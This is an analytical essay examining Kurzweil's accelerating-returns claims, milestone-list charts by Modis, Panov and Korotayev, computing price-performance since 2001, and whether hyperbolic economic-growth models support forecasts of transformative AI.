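If successive technologies each improve performance a thousandfold and last twenty years, they arrive at a steady rate and overall growth is exponential. If each lasts half as long as the one before (forty years, then twenty, then ten), infinitely many technologies fit into eighty years, and growth reaches a singularity in finite time. Kurzweil's claim falls between these cases because he has the time between major changes halving every decade, not with every change. The changes keep coming faster, but only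 finitely many occur in any finite period.

### Why a double exponential has no singularity

In his model of computing, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computers. With c and k as constants,

V = c·W

dW/dt = k·N·V

Better knowledge gives more powerful computers, and using those computers adds to knowledge. If spending is constant, W grows at the constant rate c·k·N, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil assumes that spending grows exponentially, so the growth rate of W grows exponentially too. This is a double exponential. (The solution he prints is slightly wrong, because its growth rate rises only in a straight line, but the curve he fits to the data has the right form.)

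That curve is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve's doubling time is about four years in 1900, just over two years in 1950, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the curve has a finite value on every date.

A hyperbola can look much the same for a while. If an economy starts out growing at 1% a year and its growth rate doubles every fifty years, it is 2.06 times its original size after fifty years, almost the same as the hyperbolic economy in the first worked example. After a hundred years, it is only 8.7 times its original size, while the hyperbolic economy has become infinite.

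The two differ because spending on computers in Kurzweil's equations grows exponentially at a fixed rate, however useful the computers become. If spending rose in proportion to V instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and growth would be hyperbolic. His equations also assume that research gets no harder as knowledge accumulates (φ = 1). With φ below 1, the same exponential rise in spending would eventually produce only ordinary exponential growth. The S-curves do not appear in the equations, so the model does not explain why a new technology should be ready when the old one slows down.

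### The milestone lists

Kurzweil's evidence for a law that covers all of evolution comes from charts of milestones. He plots the time between each major event and the next against how long ago the earlier one happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the computer.

One of these charts uses data from the forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer made for him. He grouped the dates into 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

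Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He fitted two curves to these complexity values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date.

In the exponential fit, each gap is a little under half the previous one. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. An exponential in the number of milestones is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, which has caused some confusion about what "exponential" progress implies. In the logistic fit, which follows an S-curve, complexity was growing fastest around 1990, and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis concluded that change would slow down,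 because the logistic curve fitted better and he thought the exponential forecast absurd, but Kurzweil used data from his study to chart acceleration.

Because the S-curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life. David LePoire points out in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

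About twenty years later, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that the exponential fit had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he could see none. The logistic fit put the next one around 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) has since used a shorter list of 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire and ending with AI, which he dates to 2023, 28 years after the internet. That is about ten years before the date from the logistic fit and fifteen years after the first date from the exponential fit.

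Modis still expects a slowdown, with the next milestone around 2050. He notes that yearly additions to world population peaked 23 to 25 years before his complexity curve does, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. But the internet came 46 years after the previous milestone and AI came 28 years after the internet, so by his own dates milestones were still arriving faster.

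### Panov's list and Korotayev's refits

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, reports that in Panov's own fit, each interval is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67 and the series converges on 2004.

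Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted both lists. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became one milestone per century, and looked for the hyperbola that matched the rates most closely. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, he found

milestones per year = 2.05 / (2029 − year)

For Panov's list, the constant is 1.89 and the singularity is in 2027. Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates. The singularities are very close to the one in late 2026 that von Foerster and his colleagues calculated from population.

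Korotayev was at first sceptical of such lists, but this agreement persuaded him that the acceleration was real. Modis and Panov had not known of each other's work and had used completely different sources, and their lists differ a good deal for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. But he attributes much of the match between the dates to coincidence, and he does not expect a singularity. World population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the predicted date, and he thinks the pace of change has begun to slow in the same way. His later paper *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) also finds that the universe developed more and more slowly for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so acceleration is not a law of all evolution.

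With a constant of about 2, each milestone comes when roughly half of the time left before the singularity has passed. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list would put the next milestones after the internet in 1995 at around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and each would be as important as the Industrial Revolution. A motivated reader could match these dates to advances in AI, which shows how little the list restricts what counts as a milestone.

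### How a list can create its own singularity

The main objection to these charts is that people remember and record more events from their own time. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Jaron Lanier asks whether such trends result from an arbitrary choice of milestones.

Suppose one important event happens every fifty years, so the pace of change is constant. A historian lists both events from the last hundred years but only a few of the older ones. The table shows the list this historian might write in the year 2000, and the list a historian with the same habits might have written in the year 1000.

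| Years before the list | Date on the list from 2000 | Date on the list from 1000 | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1200 | 200 | 400 |
| 400 | 1600 | 600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1800 | 800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 950 | none yet |

On both lists, the gap after an event is half the event's age, so the points form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart. If the gaps kept halving, infinitely many events would occur by 2000 on one list and by 1000 on the other, so the singularity falls on the date of each list even though nothing accelerated.

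Such a chart can also hardly take any other shape. The next event on a list must happen before the present, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age. The version of Modis's list that Korotayev refitted has 27 events, the oldest 10 billion years ago and the latest five years ago. To cover that range, each event must on average be about 2.3 times as old as the next, whatever the events are, so the typical gap is a little over half the age of the event before it. Korotayev's constant of about 2 therefore depends largely on how many milestones Modis chose.

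Modis combined the lists in a way that strengthens the pattern. He sorted the 302 dates into time intervals that get longer further back, each chosen to contain one cluster of events. This is a reasonable way to handle dates that span billions of years, but it tends to space the resulting milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale.

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the political blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's charts, which stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He took the line up to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

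Kelly overstates his case when he suggests that any chart with two logarithmic axes must do this. If the historian in 2000 had listed every event, all the gaps would be fifty years and the line would be flat. A sloping line therefore reflects either a real acceleration or a list that omits a larger share of older events, and we can't tell which from the chart alone.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic scale of years before the present can never reach the future, so he thinks the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. To forecast, he would plot the size of the gaps between milestones against ordinary calendar time. This is a fair reply to Drum, but it also means the milestones cannot give a date for the Singularity. Kurzweil sets that date in the chapter on computing power in his 2005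 book.

### Do fifteen lists settle it?

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen the events himself, so his 2005 book includes a chart of fifteen lists from different sources, such as encyclopaedias, museums and individual scientists. In all of them, events become more frequent closer to the present. He thinks it unlikely that so many authors would agree if the acceleration were not real.

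The chart answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but not the objection about memory. If most people know more about recent history than about ancient history, lists by fifteen people will all have the same slope. Testing this would require lists by people who lived in different centuries but used the same standard of importance. If Kurzweil is right, a list from 1500 should show the same acceleration up to that date, without events crowding together just before 1500.

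The lists are also less independent than they seem. Kurzweil took them from Modis's collection, and two are Modis's own. Modis says the other lists influenced the one he compiled himself, and he supplied the exact dates for several of them, including Sagan's and Boyer's.

The sources barely overlap for recent history. The museum's timeline ends with Columbus, and the list from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has no event between the appearance of modern humans and the present. Modis made his own list partly because only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. The date of a singularity depends mainly on the gaps between the most recent events, since moving it by thirty years barely changes how well the curve fits events from the Stone Age. Korotayev's date of 2029 for Modis's data therefore depends largely on one author's choice of a few modern milestones.

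Sagan's list uses a calendar that compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that one second represents about 475 years. He has roughly one entry per second for the last ten seconds, so his milestones are evenly spaced over the past 5,000 years and show no acceleration. Modis recognised this as an effect of the calendar format. Other ways of compiling a list can similarly create the appearance of acceleration.

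Even so, technological change has probably sped up. Stone tools often stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years, while phones changed greatly between 1990 and 2026. The charts cannot show whether the acceleration was exponential, hyperbolic or a few separate jumps like Hanson's growth modes.

### Computing since 2001

Computing is much better evidence for Kurzweil's law, because we can measure how many calculations a dollar buys. Kurzweil also published his computing forecasts in 2001, so we can compare them with what has happened since.

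Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2013.

Cheap computing fell further behind Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. The company rates it at about 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second for very low-precision arithmetic used in AI, and about 10^14 for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025. The low-precision figure is the fairer comparison, because he assumed that imitating neurons would need simpler calculations than ordinary computing. That figure is about a sixteenth of his forecast,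 which puts the hardware roughly four years behind schedule. On the standard figure, it is between eight and nine years behind.

A few years' delay is a small error for a forecast of this kind, and smaller than the uncertainty in the brain estimate. In 2006 Kurzweil gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second, and the card falls within it. But his claim that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking has done badly. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that performance per dollar in standard arithmetic doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it rises about 64-fold in fifteen years, while Kurzweil's curve rises more than 25,000-fold.

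The technologies also developed differently than Kurzweil expected. Manufacturers moved from single fast processors to chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and then to circuits specialised for AI. These changes kept computing on an exponential path, as Kurzweil had broadly predicted, but the chips still use silicon transistors rather than carbon nanotubes.

### Is innovation slowing?

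Many technologies outside computing have levelled off without a successor. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that Kurzweil chose favourable examples and ignored the many technologies that break his law. Passenger aircraft, for example, went from propellers to jets in a few decades, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 without a replacement.

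The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) that innovation as a whole had been slowing for more than a century. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. He found that the rate per person peaked in 1873 and that American patents per person peaked in 1915.

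Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to a chart of 27 milestones. Historians may also leave out recent inventions until their importance is clear, which would make innovation appear to slow near the end of a list. Other habits in compiling a list can just as easily make innovation appear to accelerate.

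Another reply is that the total number of innovations can rise even as the rate per person falls. World population grew almost fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so the rate per person could have fallen by nearly four-fifths without reducing the total number of innovations per year. If Huebner's result is right, it fits the view that ideas get harder to find. It counts against Kurzweil's assumption that research stays equally productive, but not against the claim that more researchers, human or artificial, would produce more ideas.

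Bottlenecks, however, are a more serious problem for forecasts of GWP. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar could buy rose more than a trillionfold during the twentieth century, yet US income per person kept growing at about its usual pace.

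## Whether the growth record frees AI forecasts from the bias of their era

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on computers continuing to improve, so they are open to an old objection that forecasters expect too much of the technologies advancing quickly in their own time. In the 1950s, some forecasters expected nuclear reactors to make electricity almost free. After the first spaceflights, others expected people to be living on the Moon by the end of the century. Both technologies were improving fast, but the forecasters assumed that the improvement would continue and that the rest of society would change with it. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in passenger aircraft speeds in 1960 would have made the same mistake, and people who now expect AI to transform the world may be repeating it.

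The charge of bias concerns how forecasters choose which trends to extend. Someone who lives through rapid progress in one field sees it constantly and can easily imagine more, whether or not the technology will turn out to matter much. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence for the forecast, but the forecast may still be correct. For example, someone in 1900 who was dazzled by electricity and expected it to change ordinary life would have been right.

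Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), disputes that AI has a long record of such failures. He cites a review of old AI predictions, which found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems (commercial programs for narrow tasks), and few experts then expected human-level machines soon. This is a fair defence of AI researchers, but the broader charge is based as much on forecasts about reactors and rockets as on forecasts about AI.

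Critics say that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and does not change as fast as AI forecasters expect. Karnofsky's more ambitious reply is that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, so the recent steadiness could be a "blip". Davidson and Roodman also start from ten thousand years of economic output instead of from computers. If they are right about the pattern, someone could take very fast growth seriously without being impressed by AI.

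Karnofsky uses the growth record to decide how strong the evidence about AI needs to be, rather than as his main forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. He considers the critics' point about steady growth a reason to be sceptical that it will arrive before 2036.

### Acceleration before AI

Several writers described a general acceleration long before AI could have influenced them. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the useful power people got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years since 1840. He checked this against a 30,000-horsepower passenger steamer of 1905. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no figures for earlier centuries. Remarking that "theory may assume what it likes", he suggested a doubling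 time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century.

Adams turned this into a dated forecast in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished in January 1909, collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He compared human thought to water, which becomes steam at a critical point. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted about 90,000 years and a Mechanical Phase lasted 300, from 1600 to 1900. Since 300 is the square root of 90,000, he took the square root again and gave the next phase, the Electric, about seventeen and a half years. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come around 2025.

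The method has a basic flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used to measure it. Adams worked in years, and the table applies his rule in other units, with the Mechanical Phase ending in 1900.

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
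| Days | 331 days | 18 days | within a year |

Adams therefore had a real trend in nineteenth-century power but almost no evidence for the rest of his curve. He was also unsure what would come after the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had predicted, or people might gain control of forces "on a cosmic scale".

François Meyer proposed a law of accelerating evolution in 1947. According to Roodman, Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four dates that he took to mark upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about two-fifths as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before 2200. But four dates are even easier to choose selectively than Kurzweil's milestones, and Roodman calls Meyer's explanation,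 which drew on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, pseudoscientific. In 1974 Meyer was still describing his own time as the crest of a wave that began with the origin of life.

Edward Deevey's 1960 article was a considerable improvement because it plotted estimates of population. Its chart went back a million years and used logarithmic scales for both population and time. Roodman notes that the points lie roughly along a straight line, which on those scales implies an infinite population around the present. They also rise in three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, and Hanson later designed his growth modes to match such waves. The chart therefore suits both accounts of history. Its overall line would lead a reader to expect an explosion, although the latest wave might suggest that population will level off.

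Enthusiasm for AI cannot explain the pattern these writers saw, but they all wrote while growth was speeding up around them. Adams had watched coal power grow rapidly, and Deevey's article appeared in the same year as the forecast of infinite population, when world population growth was close to its peak. They may have projected the mood of their own period onto the past as well as the future.

Davidson and Roodman wrote after half a century in which growth had not accelerated, so they were not extending a recent boom in output. But concern about AI had led them to the subject. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss such figures. Karnofsky discloses that both growth studies came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time. Interest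 in AI probably influenced which old pattern people revived and when, though it did not create the old population figures.

### A pattern that names no technology

The hyperbolic equation contains output, a growth rate and a scale effect, so someone could fit it without knowing that computers exist. AI enters through the separate argument that machines could replace human labour and so do what population growth did before fertility fell.

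This argument has an advantage over simple enthusiasm, because it specifies that a technology would have to restore the link from output to the number of workers. Reactors and rockets could not have done that, because they can supply energy or carry people into orbit but cannot do the work of a farmer, a nurse and a chemist. A forecaster who had used this test in 1960 would have avoided both errors that critics now cite.

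In his note on Cold Takes about economic history, Karnofsky lists two technologies besides AI that he thinks could start a growth explosion: a machine that copies people, and "digital people", computer simulations of human minds. Neither exists, whereas AI is improving quickly. That is a sensible reason to concentrate on AI, but it comes from the present state of technology and not from the growth record.

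Adams shows how persuasive such a match can be. Because he measured progress in power, he looked for new sources of power and found them in his own time. The dynamo had come into use around 1870. Radium then seemed to prove that energy was inexhaustible, and he compared physicists' dismay at its discovery to the Church's dismay at Galileo. He predicted that by 2000 every American would have mastered limitless energy. He named his final phase after the ether, the supposed carrier of light, which physicists soon stopped believing in.

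Electricity and radium fitted Adams's theory about as well as AI fits the ideas feedback. The modern argument has a clearer mechanism and better data, so his example does not discredit it. But a theory's fit with the leading technology of its day is weak evidence that the technology will do what the theory requires, which has to be judged by studying the technology itself.

### Base rates from a single history

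Roodman presents his model as an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An engineer taking an inside view might predict how long a railway will take to build by adding up the time for each stage. The outside view is to look at how long similar railways took. How often those railways were delayed is a base rate, and Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they take base rates into account.

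Roodman's inside view of world growth starts from the details of the present economy. Even in the UN's high projection, population growth falls from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and poorer countries will grow more slowly as they catch up. Together these suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less. For the outside view, he ignores these details and looks at how the growth rate has changed in the past as output grew. He claims only that the conflict between the two views might be informative, not that the outside view should dominate.

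A base rate for railways comes from many railways, but Roodman's 35 observations all come from the history of one world economy, so an unusual event such as the Industrial Revolution affects every later observation. A forecaster also has to choose which history to use. Extrapolating world output since 10,000 BCE gives explosive growth, while extrapolating income in the leading countries since 1820 gives steady growth, and both are outside views.

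The choice matters just as much for forecasts about AI. Karnofsky considers the argument that any given century is very unlikely to be the most important one. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He also cites a study that treats AI as a research project begun in 1956 and estimates its chance of success from the amount of effort people have put in. The study gives about a 20% chance of AI with general human abilities by 2100. The two estimates are for somewhat different questions, but both are meant as starting points before considering the details of AI, and they differ by a factor of about 200 or more.

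### The argument from ignorance

Davidson has an argument that requires less confidence in any equation. Even if we do not trust explanations of why growth sped up over the long run, or why it then became steady, we still know that it rose a great deal. He thinks it would be strange to rule out another rise because of only 120 years of steady growth.

A simple rule gives a rough idea of how much room this leaves. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. By his reasoning, the chance that an unbroken run of n years continues for another m years is

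(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If growth has been steady for 120 years (n = 120), the chance that it stays steady for another 75 (m = 75) is about 62%, so the chance of some break in the pattern by around the end of the century is about 38%. If the steady growth began in 1820, the chance of a break is about 27%.

That is enough to make confident dismissal unreasonable, but the rule applies to any break, including a fall in growth to zero or a rise from 3% to 5%. Davidson himself finds stagnation highly plausible. Only part of the 38% therefore belongs to explosive growth, and the rule gives no way to work out how large that part is and no reason to favour AI over any other cause.

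### What a 5% weight does to a forecast

A forecaster who takes both views seriously can give each a weight. The table combines a conventional forecast, in which output grows by exactly 2.5% a year, with Roodman's model, in which output explodes by 2047 in half of the futures and by 2100 in nearly all of them. The weights are illustrative. Since infinite output is impossible, the last row assumes that an explosion stops at 1,000 times 2019 output.

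| | Conventional forecast only | Hyperbolic model at 5% | Hyperbolic model at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion by 2047 | 0 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Chance of an explosion by 2100 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Median output in 2100 (2019 = 1) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Average output in 2100 (2019 = 1) | 7.4 | 57 | 206 |

The most likely future is the same in every column, but the chance of an extreme one changes. Because Roodman's model makes an explosion by 2100 nearly certain, that chance is almost equal to the weight someone chose to give the model. The calculation shows what a given weight implies, but the weight itself has to be chosen on other grounds.

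Average output is a worse guide because it depends almost entirely on the assumed limit. Even with a 5% weight on the hyperbolic model, a limit of 1,000 makes the average nearly eight times the conventional figure. With a limit of 10,000, the average would be about 507, and without a limit it would be infinite for any weight above zero. A forecaster who reasons from average output can therefore make the hyperbolic model seem overwhelmingly important while barely believing it.

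The weight on the hyperbolic forecast should also change as new figures arrive. If the ordinary growth since 2019 were four times as probable on the conventional forecast as on the hyperbolic one, a weight of 20% would fall to about 6%, and a weight of 5% to just over 1%. Ordinary growth counts against Roodman's equation as it stands, but it hardly affects Davidson's explanation, in which growth stays ordinary until machines can replace people.

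### Counting AI progress twice

Forecasters can use the growth record to rebut the charge of era bias only if excitement about AI has not already influenced how much weight they give it. Suppose someone who has seen only the growth figures gives the hyperbolic model a 5% probability. They then learn that AI is improving rapidly, and judge that this is three times as likely if an acceleration is coming as it would be otherwise. Their probability should rise from 5% to about 14%.

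It is a mistake to start at 14% because AI has made a growth explosion easier to believe, attribute that figure to economic history, and then count AI progress again as new evidence. The same threefold adjustment then raises the figure to 32%. Few people would do this deliberately, but anyone who first met the growth argument while reading about AI will find it hard to say how much weight they would have given it otherwise.

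As a sensible safeguard, a table on Cold Takes lists estimates based on AI itself separately from arguments about the burden of proof. These estimates include a survey of AI researchers, which implies a chance of about 50% by 2060, and a calculation of what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain, which gives about 50% by 2055.

Those dates are close to Roodman's median of 2047, and Karnofsky remarks that the growth projection is not far from his own probabilities, which reach about 50% by 2060. But the agreement on timing is probably a coincidence. Roodman got his date by extending a curve, and on Davidson's account the feedback behind that curve broke down around 1880. If so, the date on which the curve would have reached infinity has no bearing on when engineers will build machines that can replace people. The growth record might still help us predict what such machines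 would do to the economy.

### If the historical pattern fails

Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic pattern suggests, largely because so little is known about premodern growth. Davidson also argues from how little we know, and the two positions are compatible. If the premodern figures are weak evidence, they don't justify putting a high weight on continued acceleration, but the recent figures don't justify ruling it out either. Garfinkel's criticism is a good reason to prefer something like the 5% column to the 20% one.

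Other sceptics use the growth record as evidence for a slowdown. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, yet growth has fallen from 5% a year in the 1960s to closer to 3% now. They argue that in estimates of earlier output, three doublings always brought faster growth, so the long acceleration may be over. Growth must slow eventually in any case. Karnofsky himself calculates that the present rate cannot last more than about another 8,000 years.

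Growth has departed from its earlier pattern, but the comparison rests on few cases. Output has doubled only about fifteen times since 10,000 BCE, which makes five separate runs of three doublings. The latest run is the exception, and the figures for the earlier ones depend mostly on guesses about ancient population. Falling fertility could also explain why growth stopped speeding up. The slowdown is therefore stronger evidence against simply extending the curve than against the claim that AI could make growth speed up again.

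If better data one day rule out a long acceleration, Karnofsky would fall back on Hanson's growth modes, which also suggest a good chance of a dramatic speed-up this century. He admits there is no strong reason for new modes to follow a regular pattern, but adds that standard growth models would still predict explosive growth if machines could do the work of people. The case for expecting transformative AI would survive, though it would be, in his words, "some amount weaker".

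This is reasonable as a claim about growth theory, because those models do not rely on ancient population figures. But the concession matters more for the charge of era bias, because the long record was supposed to provide a reason to expect explosive growth that was independent of watching AI. Without that record, the forecast depends on theories about what would happen if machines replaced human labour, and on evidence that they will, which comes from the AI systems of the forecasters' own time. A critic who thinks those systems are overrated can accept all the growth models and still reject the forecast.
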